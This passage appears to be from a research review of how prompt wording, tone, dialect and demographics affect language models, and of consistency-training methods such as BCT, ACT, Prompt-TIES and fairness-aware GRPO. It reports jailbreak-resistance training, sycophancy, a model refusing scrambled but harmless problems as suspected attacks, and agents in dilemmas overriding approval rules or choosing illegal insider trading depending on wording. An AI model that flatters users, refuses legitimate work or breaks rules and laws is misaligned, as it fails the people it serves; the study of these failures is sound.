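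Sadrieh also calculated a separate gradient for each wording in Llama3.2-1B. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the loss. For 57 percent of the weights, the gradients for at least two wordings had opposite signs. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, canceled about a fifth of their size.

Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, merges the gradients in three steps:

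1. For each wording, set the smallest 20 percent of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the entries with the same sign as the total.

Suppose four wordings give +4, +3, −2 and +0.1 for one weight, and the 0.1 is small enough to be dropped. The remaining values have a positive total, so only the positive ones, 4 and 3, are averaged, giving a merged value of 3.5. An ordinary average of all four would be about 1.3. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops values at random instead of dropping the smallest.

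Sadrieh measured the variance of each example's score across wordings, then averaged it over the examples that the model solved in at least one wording. On the two small models, gradient merging nearly halved this average, to about 0.06. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a variance of 0.06 corresponds to solving a problem in about 94 percent of wordings, and 0.12 to solving it in about 86 percent.

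This measure can improve when a model gets worse. If a model used to solve a problem in half of its wordings and now fails all of them, the problem is no longer counted in the average and the variance falls. Sadrieh compared answers to six examples by hand. The model trained with Prompt-TIES answered four of them the same way in every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong. On Llama3.2-1B, the lower variance came with some loss of accuracy compared with the best ways of mixing templates.

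The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and suspects that this is the reason. But these models were also smaller than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from the effect of size.

### Copying the response to a clean prompt

If a model answers well when a prompt contains no distraction, that answer can serve as the training target. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, BCT, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They saved GPT-3.5-Turbo's response to a question, added a remark in which the user suggests an answer, and trained the model to give the saved response to the new prompt.

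The method needs no labeled answers, but it trains the model on its own mistakes as well as its correct solutions. If a developer used the open models' solutions to the calmly worded GSM8K problems in *TEMPER* as targets without checking them, about a fifth of the targets would be wrong.

Chua and colleagues measured bias as the increase in how often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. Training reduced this increase from 23 to 3 points on new question sets. The increase also fell to 16 points in a control model trained on its own responses to prompts without that push, so part of the reduction came from further training of any kind.

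Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that matches hidden states instead of responses. Their activation consistency training, or ACT, uses this loss:

loss = average of ‖h(x_wrapped) − h₀(x_clean)‖²

The wrapped prompt is the clean prompt with distracting text added. Here h is the hidden state of the model being trained, h₀ is the hidden state of the original model, and the average covers every layer and all the positions compared.

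The two methods were about equally good at stopping models from agreeing with a user's wrong answer. BCT was better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a harmful request. On one test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. But the model also refused more harmless requests, and Irpan and colleagues warn that such training could teach models to ignore too much. For example, a model trained to disregard complaints might miss a number mentioned in one.

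ACT is also poorly suited to emotional rewrites. Irpan and colleagues found that training went wrong when they compared hidden states at every position, so they compared them only over the identical text at the end of both prompts. When an emotional remark comes before an unchanged problem, that text covers the whole problem. In the shortened disgusted Elvis problem, it covers only the final question, and the full version rewords even that question. BCT doesn't have this limit because it compares only the responses.

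### Why ordinary reinforcement learning misses the gap

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common version called GRPO adjusts each score by comparing it with the other responses to the same prompt:

adjusted reward = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model solves the calm version of a problem in three of four attempts and the angry version in one of four. After the adjustment, each correct answer gets a reward of 0.58 in the calm group and 1.73 in the angry group. The adjusted rewards average zero in each group, so they don't show that the model did worse on the angry version. Training still favors correct answers to both versions, but it doesn't compare the model's results on one with its results on the other.

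This matters more when the score comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict which responses people prefer. Demir and colleagues had a reward model called Skywork score identical responses to prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. On average, it scored a response about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black person, and likewise for a man instead of a woman.

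This constant advantage applies to every response in a group, so GRPO removes it. But the reward model also scored responses higher under the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO doesn't remove that difference, so it rewards a model for tailoring its responses to race and gender even when neither is relevant.

### Four ways to compare a pair

Demir and colleagues tried four ways of comparing the two prompts in a pair during training. They applied each only to the pairs they had labeled "invariant".

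| Method | How it compares the prompts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalizes differences in next-token probabilities | Also penalizes harmless differences, such as "he" and "she" |
| Reward Symmetrization | Scores each response under both prompts and averages the scores | Prefers scores of 10 and 2 to scores of 5 and 5 |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Penalizes a gap between the two prompts' average rewards | The reward model may score the prompts on different scales |
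| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Compares both sets of responses under the same prompt | Needs a reliable way to swap demographic words |

The last method depends on a function called τ (tau), a fixed set of rules that swaps a female patient for a male one or the reverse. The rules determine whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", and they do not change quotations or phrases such as "Black Friday".

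If y is a response to the female prompt x, and y′ is a response to the male prompt x′, the method reduces this loss, where r is the reward and E is the average over responses:

loss = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

In the first bracket, both sets of responses are scored as answers to the female prompt, after τ has rewritten the male ones. If the reward model adds 3 points to everything under that prompt, both averages rise by 3 and the difference stays the same. The second bracket does the same under the male prompt, so any remaining gap comes from the responses.

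The function τ has limits even for this task. It doesn't change names, and it swaps the gendered words for everyone in the response, so a man's advice to his son becomes a woman's advice to her daughter.

### What the training changed

Demir and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 10,000 prompts without any people in them. It treated demographic groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary GRPO made it more helpful but widened the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a request. GRPO also lowered model judges' scores for equal treatment in substance, tone, assumed ability and unrequested comments about identity.

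All four alternatives reduced this harm while improving general quality about as much as ordinary GRPO. The judges scored the version with τ highest, but no method kept the model as even-handed as it was at the start. The three judges' ratings agreed only modestly after allowing for chance, so small differences between methods mean little.

Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended questions. When asked about saving money, one model trained this way told a Black user to connect with Black financial leaders and a white user to consult a financial advisor. The two replies started out alike and then diverged, and matching probabilities one token at a time didn't prevent this.

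Demir and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn selective invariance. They mixed in prompts where race or gender should affect the response, and applied their methods only to pairs where the response should stay the same. The model learned the distinction only in part. The judges' scores for the responses that should differ stayed close to the starting level, while ordinary GRPO lowered them. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as with ordinary GRPO, and the version with τ did worse than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment.

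Other researchers make the comparison between answers part of the reward. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards each answer for resembling the answers to other paraphrases of the same question, and adds a reward for accuracy when the correct answer is known. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards responses for containing similar amounts of information. That wouldn't be enough for a math problem, because two different answers, such as 54 and 234, can contain the same amount of information.

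### Training on emotional text

Reichman and colleagues trained models on emotional text and tried to keep emotion from affecting the rest of the hidden state. They first found the directions in which hidden states differ most between emotional versions of the same sentence. During training, they removed those directions from the hidden state h:

h_rest = (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ)

V contains the emotional directions, μ is the average hidden state, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. They then penalized differences in h_rest between two emotional versions of the same passage. The hidden state can still encode that a passage is sad, but the rest of it should stay the same.

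They trained three models on each of four sets of questions about passages and tested every model on all four sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and training set.

| Test set | Original passages | With emotional rewrites | With rewrites and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (neutral) | 57.3 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| TweetQA | 66.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
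| FriendsQA | 46.7 | 47.5 | 52.9 |
| AURA-QA (balanced across emotions) | 43.1 | 38.8 | 41.4 |

Adding emotional rewrites to the training data helped little by itself. The penalty raised scores on three test sets, but on AURA-QA, which has the most varied emotions, models trained on the original passages still did best. When the training data also came from AURA-QA, models averaged 49.7 percent when trained on the original passages and 43.6 percent when trained on the rewrites with the penalty.

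Some of the gain on FriendsQA comes from a weak baseline. One model scored 38.3 percent after ordinary training on FriendsQA, lower than it scored after training on any of the other sets, so that run probably went wrong. Without that run, the average gain is 4.7 points instead of 6.2.

The experiment also didn't compare answers to calm and emotional versions of the same passage, so the higher scores show that the models became better at reading, but not that tone affected them less.

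### Transfer to other kinds of change

Developers can't train on every way a person might word a problem, so it matters whether training on one kind of change helps with another. The most relevant evidence for dialect comes from *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), in which researchers continued training language models on text with deliberate changes, such as altered characters, but no examples of the dialects they later tested. Every type of change they tried improved results on dialect. Altered characters worked best in six of nine combinations of language and task, though the differences were often small.

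Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that whether training against one problem also reduces another depends on what the training keeps the same across prompts. Training a model with BCT to resist jailbreaks also made it less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer. Methods that match internal states transferred differently, and in one setting they worsened the problem they were meant to fix.

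| Training | Tested on a kind of change absent from training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues: user suggests an answer | Yes, eight other biases | Bias fell by 37% on average |
| Gautam and colleagues: jailbreaks | Yes, user suggests an answer | Improved with BCT |
| *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*: altered text | Yes, dialect | Improved |
| Irpan and colleagues: jailbreaks | No, but some of the jailbreaks were new | Improved |
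| Yu and colleagues: paraphrases | No, only paraphrases | Improved |
| Sadrieh: templates | No, only new tasks and templates | Less variance on small models |
| Demir and colleagues: race and gender | No, only new prompts with the same swaps | Smaller gaps than with ordinary GRPO |
| Reichman and colleagues: emotional rewrites | No, only other question sets | Mixed |

Not all of the 37 percent reduction in the top row came from BCT, because the control model's bias also fell, by 12 percent. Varying the wording of the training text helped too. Chua and colleagues worded the user's suggestion in 64 ways, and when they used only one wording, bias fell by 20 percent.

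Of the biases tested, an irrelevant fact added to the question is the most similar to an emotional remark. Training reduced its effect from 14 to 6 points, compared with 12 for the control. But when the model had to choose the better of two texts, its choice depended on their order almost as often after training (49 percent) as before (51 percent). Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. An emotional rewrite presents the same difficulty, because the disgust is in the sentences that state the facts. Training on emotional remarks may therefore do little to reduce the effect of emotional rewrites.

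### Applying these methods to emotion and dialect

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning on matched calm and emotional problems, so how well the methods would work there is unknown. The version of Demir and colleagues' method that uses τ would be the hardest to adapt. A list of word pairs can turn "she" into "he", but it can't turn a reply to an angry user into the reply a calm user would get. A trained translator like the one in *TEMPER* might be able to, but it sometimes changes facts, and the reward model would then score the translator's errors as differences between the replies. Converting replies to or from a dialect carries the same risk.

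A difference in tone may also be desirable. A student who writes in despair might welcome a kind sentence before the solution, but Response Matching would penalize that sentence. Training could avoid this by comparing only the answers and the steps that lead to them.

BCT needs a clean version of each prompt. Researchers have one when they start with a calm problem and rewrite it, but a message from a real angry user has no calm original. A developer could create one by rewriting the message in a neutral tone, but would then have to check that no facts had changed. For a prompt written in dialect, the clean version would presumably be in Standard English. Training the model to copy the solution from its reply to the clean version seems harmless, but if it also learned to copy that reply's style, the developer would be deciding for users how they want to be addressed.

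Problems with checkable answers avoid several of these difficulties. The program needs neither a reward model nor τ, because it can reward a correct answer directly and the correct answer, such as 54 miles, is the same in any tone. Reward Expectation Matching would still need to change, because it closes a gap partly by lowering the average reward of the version that does better. Here, that would make the model worse at calm problems.

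In the example with three correct calm answers and one correct angry answer, the formula and settings that Demir and colleagues used would raise the reward for the correct angry answer from 1.73 to 1.81 and lower the reward for each correct calm answer from 0.58 to 0.56. The reduction is small, but it serves no purpose when the right answer is known. A developer could keep only the part of the formula that raises the reward for the weaker version.

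Reinforcement learning can't help if the model fails every attempt at the angry version, because all the rewards in that group are zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. If the model can solve the calm version, BCT could first train it to give that solution to the angry version. Reinforcement learning could follow once some of the angry attempts succeed.

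## What counts as progress and why the gap is treated as central

Suppose a developer trains a model on matched calm and angry problems, then tests it on 400 new ones. The accuracy drop from calm to angry wording shrinks from 6 points to 2, which suggests progress, but other rows of this invented example are less encouraging.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calm versions solved | 320 (80%) | 320 (80%) |
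| Angry versions solved | 296 (74%) | 312 (78%) |
| Accuracy drop | 6 points | 2 points |
| Broken by the angry wording | 40 | 32 |
| Repaired by the angry wording | 16 | 24 |
| Flip rate | 14% | 14% |
| Dialect versions solved (no dialect in training) | 292 (73%) | 292 (73%) |
| Versions with new numbers solved | 316 (79%) | 296 (74%) |

The smaller drop is real in one respect, because accuracy on the calm versions didn't fall. If the calm score had fallen to 76 percent and the angry score had stayed at 74, the drop would also be 2 points, but no user would be better off. Singh and colleagues' extraction method similarly narrowed the gap between clinical and patient voices by lowering both scores.

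The flip rate hasn't improved. The angry wording still changes the result on 56 problems, and the average looks better only because breaks and repairs now nearly cancel out. A developer who does reduce flips should also rerun the calm versions, because lowering the temperature makes all answers more repeatable and so can reduce flips without making the model less sensitive to wording.

The unchanged dialect score suggests that the model learned to handle angry text and little else. *Beyond Compression* (2026) uses similar reasoning to check whether training has improved a model's mathematics. Its test includes the original wording of 100 competition problems, along with three paraphrases, three versions with new numbers and five translations of each. A real improvement should appear across all the versions, while one that depends on familiar wording should appear mainly on the originals.

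The last row is worrying because the model now solves 20 fewer problems when the numbers change. The training may have taught it to give a familiar answer regardless of the text. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* measures the two abilities separately. Nearly all the models it covers responded to large changes in a question, but their flip rates often exceeded 20 percent even for changes of zero strength. Training should lower the flip rate for zero-strength changes without making models less responsive to large ones.

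The problems must also be hard enough for the model to fail some of them. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with the proof checker Lean. The system solved all 30 problems of AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition, in both their original and paraphrased wording, which is a clear ceiling effect. Without the system, a large model scored 3.3 percentage points lower on the paraphrases and a small one scored 10 points lower, but these drops amount to only one and three problems. Even if the small model failed the paraphrases of three problems it had solved in the original wording, and the reverse never happened, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25.

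Thomas and Thomas found more failures on harder theorems. Their nine models were right on 86 to 96 percent of the theorems in the first set but only 38 to 81 percent in a harder set of 100. On the harder set, every model had an invariance failure score of at least 17 percent. More accurate models had been steadier on the easier theorems, but that relationship didn't hold across the two sets. Harder theorems may also be harder to paraphrase correctly, so some of these failures may come from faulty paraphrases.

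### The trend across model generations

Newer models solve more problems in every wording, but the average drop in accuracy when problems are reworded doesn't always shrink. The table shows accuracy in percent for three generations of OpenAI models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Test | Model | Original wording | Average paraphrase | Every paraphrase right |
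|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 94.0 | 89.2 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-3.5 | 44.8 | 43.3 | 35.9 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o | 79.2 | 78.3 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 88.1 |

GPT-4.1 is much more dependable than GPT-3.5, yet on both tests its accuracy falls more, on average, when problems are paraphrased. A weak model has fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones that a change in wording can happen to correct. Faulty paraphrases also lower a strong model's score more, because it would have solved nearly all the original problems, so some of GPT-4.1's remaining loss may come from errors in the paraphrases.

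Larger models are usually less sensitive to wording too. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found this pattern among models in the same series. But Sadrieh cites an older test in which the largest Llama 2 chat model varied slightly more between prompts than the smallest. The largest model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

Models may also have become sensitive to different things. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that early models depended heavily on the wording and order of a prompt's worked examples, while later ones may react more to the requested output format or the available tools. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that the trend differs between companies, with techniques such as chain of thought making less difference to newer GPT models but often more to newer Qwen models. However,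 that study measured whether the techniques help, not whether rewording does harm.

The largest gap between frontier and open models comes from the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, in which Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues applied 13 mechanical changes to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Some changes insert "not not" before a word or redefine words, such as making "most" mean "least". Others reverse the text, weave two problems together or write the text along a zigzag in a grid. Every prompt except those with "not not" included instructions for decoding it.

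GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, while open models lost up to 54 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

Much of the open models' drop in accuracy probably comes from trouble decoding the text rather than solving the problem. All the models handled "not not" and redefined words fairly well, and these changes are the closest to ordinary rewording. The open models did worst when a change broke words into separate letters, which is hard for a program that reads text in longer pieces. Even Gemini solved only 65 percent of the 2024 problems when the text snaked up and down in columns, compared with 99 percent when it snaked back and forth in rows.

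Decoding also makes the model write more before it starts on the mathematics. To see whether that matters, Golikov and colleagues had models solve several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last. Every open model did worse on that problem than when given it alone. In the middle and late layers of the models they examined, 10 to 16.5 percent of the attention went to the earlier problems. A model could therefore fail a scrambled problem partly because its decoding work interferes with the mathematics.

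The models that followed GPT-5.4 seem to be steadier still. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested them on simple tasks such as counting objects in a picture or sorting a list. The benchmark has 136 families of four similar prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times. From these runs the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four prompts correctly four times each. If cⱼ is the number of correct answers to prompt j:

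chance of 16 correct answers = Πⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

This is a severe standard. One wrong answer among the 24 runs cuts a family's score from 100 to 33 percent.

| Model | Single answers right (%) | All 16 right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3 | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
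| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |

The table exaggerates the trend because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of seven older models had failed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the seven, so the selection lowered their scores. The selection can't explain the whole trend, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were not among the seven and still scored far below their successors.

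The benchmark is also only a loose test of wording, because the four prompts in a family can have different answers and 58 percent of the prompts include an image. Errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. On average, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails even when the text is unchanged. *TEMPER* tests emotional rewrites, but the newest OpenAI model it includes is GPT-5.4, so the trend since then is unknown.

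### Whether ordinary benchmarks overstate ability

Researchers disagree about whether the remaining gap is a central problem or a shrinking one. Kelly and colleagues, among others, consider it important. They argue that standard benchmarks show what a model can do at its best but not how often it fails in repeated use.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about wording in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They asked models for short answers with an exact number of words and used a program to count them. The table shows how often eleven models complied under some of the wordings, where N is the required number of words.

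| Instruction | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9 |

Negative wording isn't the whole explanation, since the double negative didn't lower compliance. In a second test with nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end lowered compliance from 54.9 to 36.7 percent, almost as much as the "avoid" version did. Wording also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N", and 24.1 percent of the pairs of models with different scores switched order. A benchmark that used only one of these sentences would therefore measure both how well a model counts and how well it handles that sentence. Zhan and colleagues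 recommend reporting both the average score across wordings and the score on the worst one.

The best objection is that these effects become small when a strong model works on a problem it can solve. The models in this test complied only about half the time even with the plain instruction, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off. GPT-5.4 lost only about a point on emotional GSM8K problems, and GPT-5 lost about the same on Kirtane and colleagues' new stories. A few faulty rewrites could explain most of these losses. A benchmark that overstates accuracy by a point is still a good guide for most purposes.

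A small average drop in accuracy can still matter to someone who needs every answer to be right. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5 paraphrases of factual questions that it had answered correctly. On their first question set, the error rate was 9.8 percent for a single paraphrase and 25.3 percent for the worst of several. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers trained the paraphrasing model to cause mistakes. Errors also matter more when they keep affecting the same people, such as speakers of a particular dialect. The case against neutral benchmarks is therefore strong in these situations, but it is weak for someone who only wants to know roughly how good a frontier model is at arithmetic.

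### Whether sensitivity to wording means pattern matching

Golikov and colleagues also argue that a model that understood the concepts in a problem would not be thrown off by changes in how the problem is presented. They infer from the open models' failures that much of these models' skill is fitted to the standard presentation of problems rather than to the underlying logic. Wasi and colleagues' view that invariance is a fundamental property of reasoning leads to the same conclusion.

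But people are inconsistent too, and this isn't usually taken to mean that they can't reason. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked five open models and people recruited online to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it, using several versions of the same instructions. For 8 of the 18 altered versions, people's answers differed significantly from those given under the original instructions, while chance alone would produce about one such difference.

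Some of those eight changed the task itself, for example by replacing five labels with a seven-point scale, so different answers were reasonable. Others should have made no difference, but reversing the order of the labels changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelling the labels changed their choice of emotion. Li and colleagues still conclude that typos and label order affect models more than people. Their comparison is limited because both tasks are subjective. Each person also saw only one version of a task's instructions, so the comparison can show that a group's answers shifted, but not how often one person would have changed an answer.

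The human results in *Humanity's First Exam* also suggest that a mistake on an easy task is poor evidence that the solver lacks the ability. People working without tools solved 90.8 percent of the benchmark's original prompts, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.8 percent of all prompts. The comparison is rough, since Kelly and colleagues removed prompts that most people found hard and chose ones that older models had failed. But the reviewers attributed all the human errors on these prompts to the people rather than to unclear questions.

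A model may also get a reworded problem wrong because of how it had to respond. In *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026), five models attempted the same problems as stories, as equations and in paraphrase. Paraphrasing lowered scores when the models had to answer directly. Some models that had scored badly did much better when they could write and run code, so they had abilities that their direct answers hadn't shown. But using code didn't make every model less sensitive to how a problem was presented.

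Wrong answers can be better evidence of pattern matching than sensitivity alone. When Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8 percent came from a model solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. A model that gives the textbook answer to an altered riddle has probably matched it to a familiar one. Most of the other errors had different causes, such as miscounting objects. And a model that depended only on familiar phrases should have failed when Golikov and colleagues redefined "most" as "least", but the models mostly handled the change. Pattern matching therefore explains some failures, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show which ones.

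### Whether tested values hold under other words

The most far-reaching argument concerns values and safety. If a model's choices depend on wording, a test that shows it behaving well in one wording may not predict what it does in another. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this with nine models acting as agents in three dilemmas:

- **Chemical spill:** An agent detects a leak at a plant. An engineer wants it to intervene at once, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
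- **Upsell:** A support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost.
- **Privacy question:** A customer asks a financial company's agent how the company uses personal data. The agent can answer directly or, as its instructions prefer, send a link to the policy.

The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma and raised the stakes in five steps. In the upsell, for instance, the extra cost rises from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times at a temperature of 0.7.

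They argue that a model can't be aligned with any set of values unless it has a coherent policy, meaning a consistent way of getting from situations to choices. Such a policy has to meet four conditions. Paraphrasing should not change the model's choices (stability), and rising stakes should move them in only one direction, if at all (monotonicity). The model should choose the same way nearly every time in the same situation (decisiveness). It should also take the option that everyone involved prefers, if there is one and the rules allow it (Pareto viability). None of these conditions requires the researchers to decide which side of the dilemma is right.

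With five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, they calculate stability as:

S = 1 − √[(1/5) · Σⱼ vⱼ / 0.30]

Here vⱼ is the variance between the paraphrases at level j after subtracting sampling noise, and 0.30 is its largest possible value. If three paraphrases at one level always lead the model to act and two never do, while wording has no effect at the other four levels, S is 0.55.

The table combines the four conditions into one score per dilemma, from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest difference, in percentage points, between two paraphrases at the same level of stakes.

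| Model | Chemical spill | Privacy question | Upsell | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 |
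| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 |

No model met all four conditions in all three dilemmas, and success in one dilemma didn't predict success in another. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". They see two possible explanations for the inconsistency. A model may have an underlying policy that wording partly obscures, in which case training for consistency could help. Or it may have no policy behind its varying choices, in which case developers would have to rely on restricting what the agent can do.

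The main objection is that the dilemmas make a model's choice easy to change. Each has two defensible options, and on the privacy question six of the nine models each chose the two about equally often. In the upsell, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96 percent of the time at the lowest price and 2 percent at the highest. At some price in between, the reasons on each side must nearly balance, and a slight change of emphasis could decide the recommendation. The 99-point figure is also the most extreme result from nine models, three dilemmas and five levels of stakes. Four models scored at least 0.98 on the chemical spill.

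But a close decision doesn't fully explain such a large shift. Going from 0.5 to 99.5 percent takes a change of 10.6 in log-odds, about twenty times the change needed to go from 50 to 62 percent. At that level of stakes, the wording almost completely determined what Claude did. One possible reason is that a paraphrase changed more than the wording. The researchers say they kept every morally relevant feature the same, but they describe no independent check of this.

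Libert and colleagues also ran versions in which added facts made one option clearly right, which offers a way to test the objection. GPT-5.4 made the right choice every time on the privacy question, though its answers had been inconsistent when either choice was defensible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only about 72 percent of the time, because it kept disclosing details even after being told that the company's documents contained errors. But the researchers pooled the results across paraphrases, and the pooled figures don't show whether wording mattered in these clear cases.

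Their earlier experiment on insider trading is closer to a clear case because the tempting option is illegal. Llama 3.3 70B chose the illegal option between 0 and 88.7 percent of the time, depending on how the scenario was worded. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never chose it in 27,000 trials. Those three may have a firm rule against insider trading, or they may have recognized a published test.

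*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that paraphrasing had no reliable effect on what four models chose to deal with first in 262 questions. Two other models had checked that each paraphrase kept the original's meaning and constraints. But the study compared average rates, so changes in opposite directions on individual questions could have canceled out.

Together with Chun and Elkins's results on written rules, this suggests that strong models can be consistent when a case is clear, but that testing one wording is a poor guide to their behavior when a case is unclear. Three dilemmas don't establish Libert and colleagues' broader claim, and they partly acknowledge this by presenting the scores as a demonstration of their method. They also warn that training a model to score well could make it follow rules rigidly. Someone could accept inconsistent choices in evenly balanced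 dilemmas and still want a model to reliably refuse to help with a crime.

Safety behavior needs a stricter test than ordinary paraphrasing, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works. The worst wording therefore matters more than the average, even if most users never come across it.
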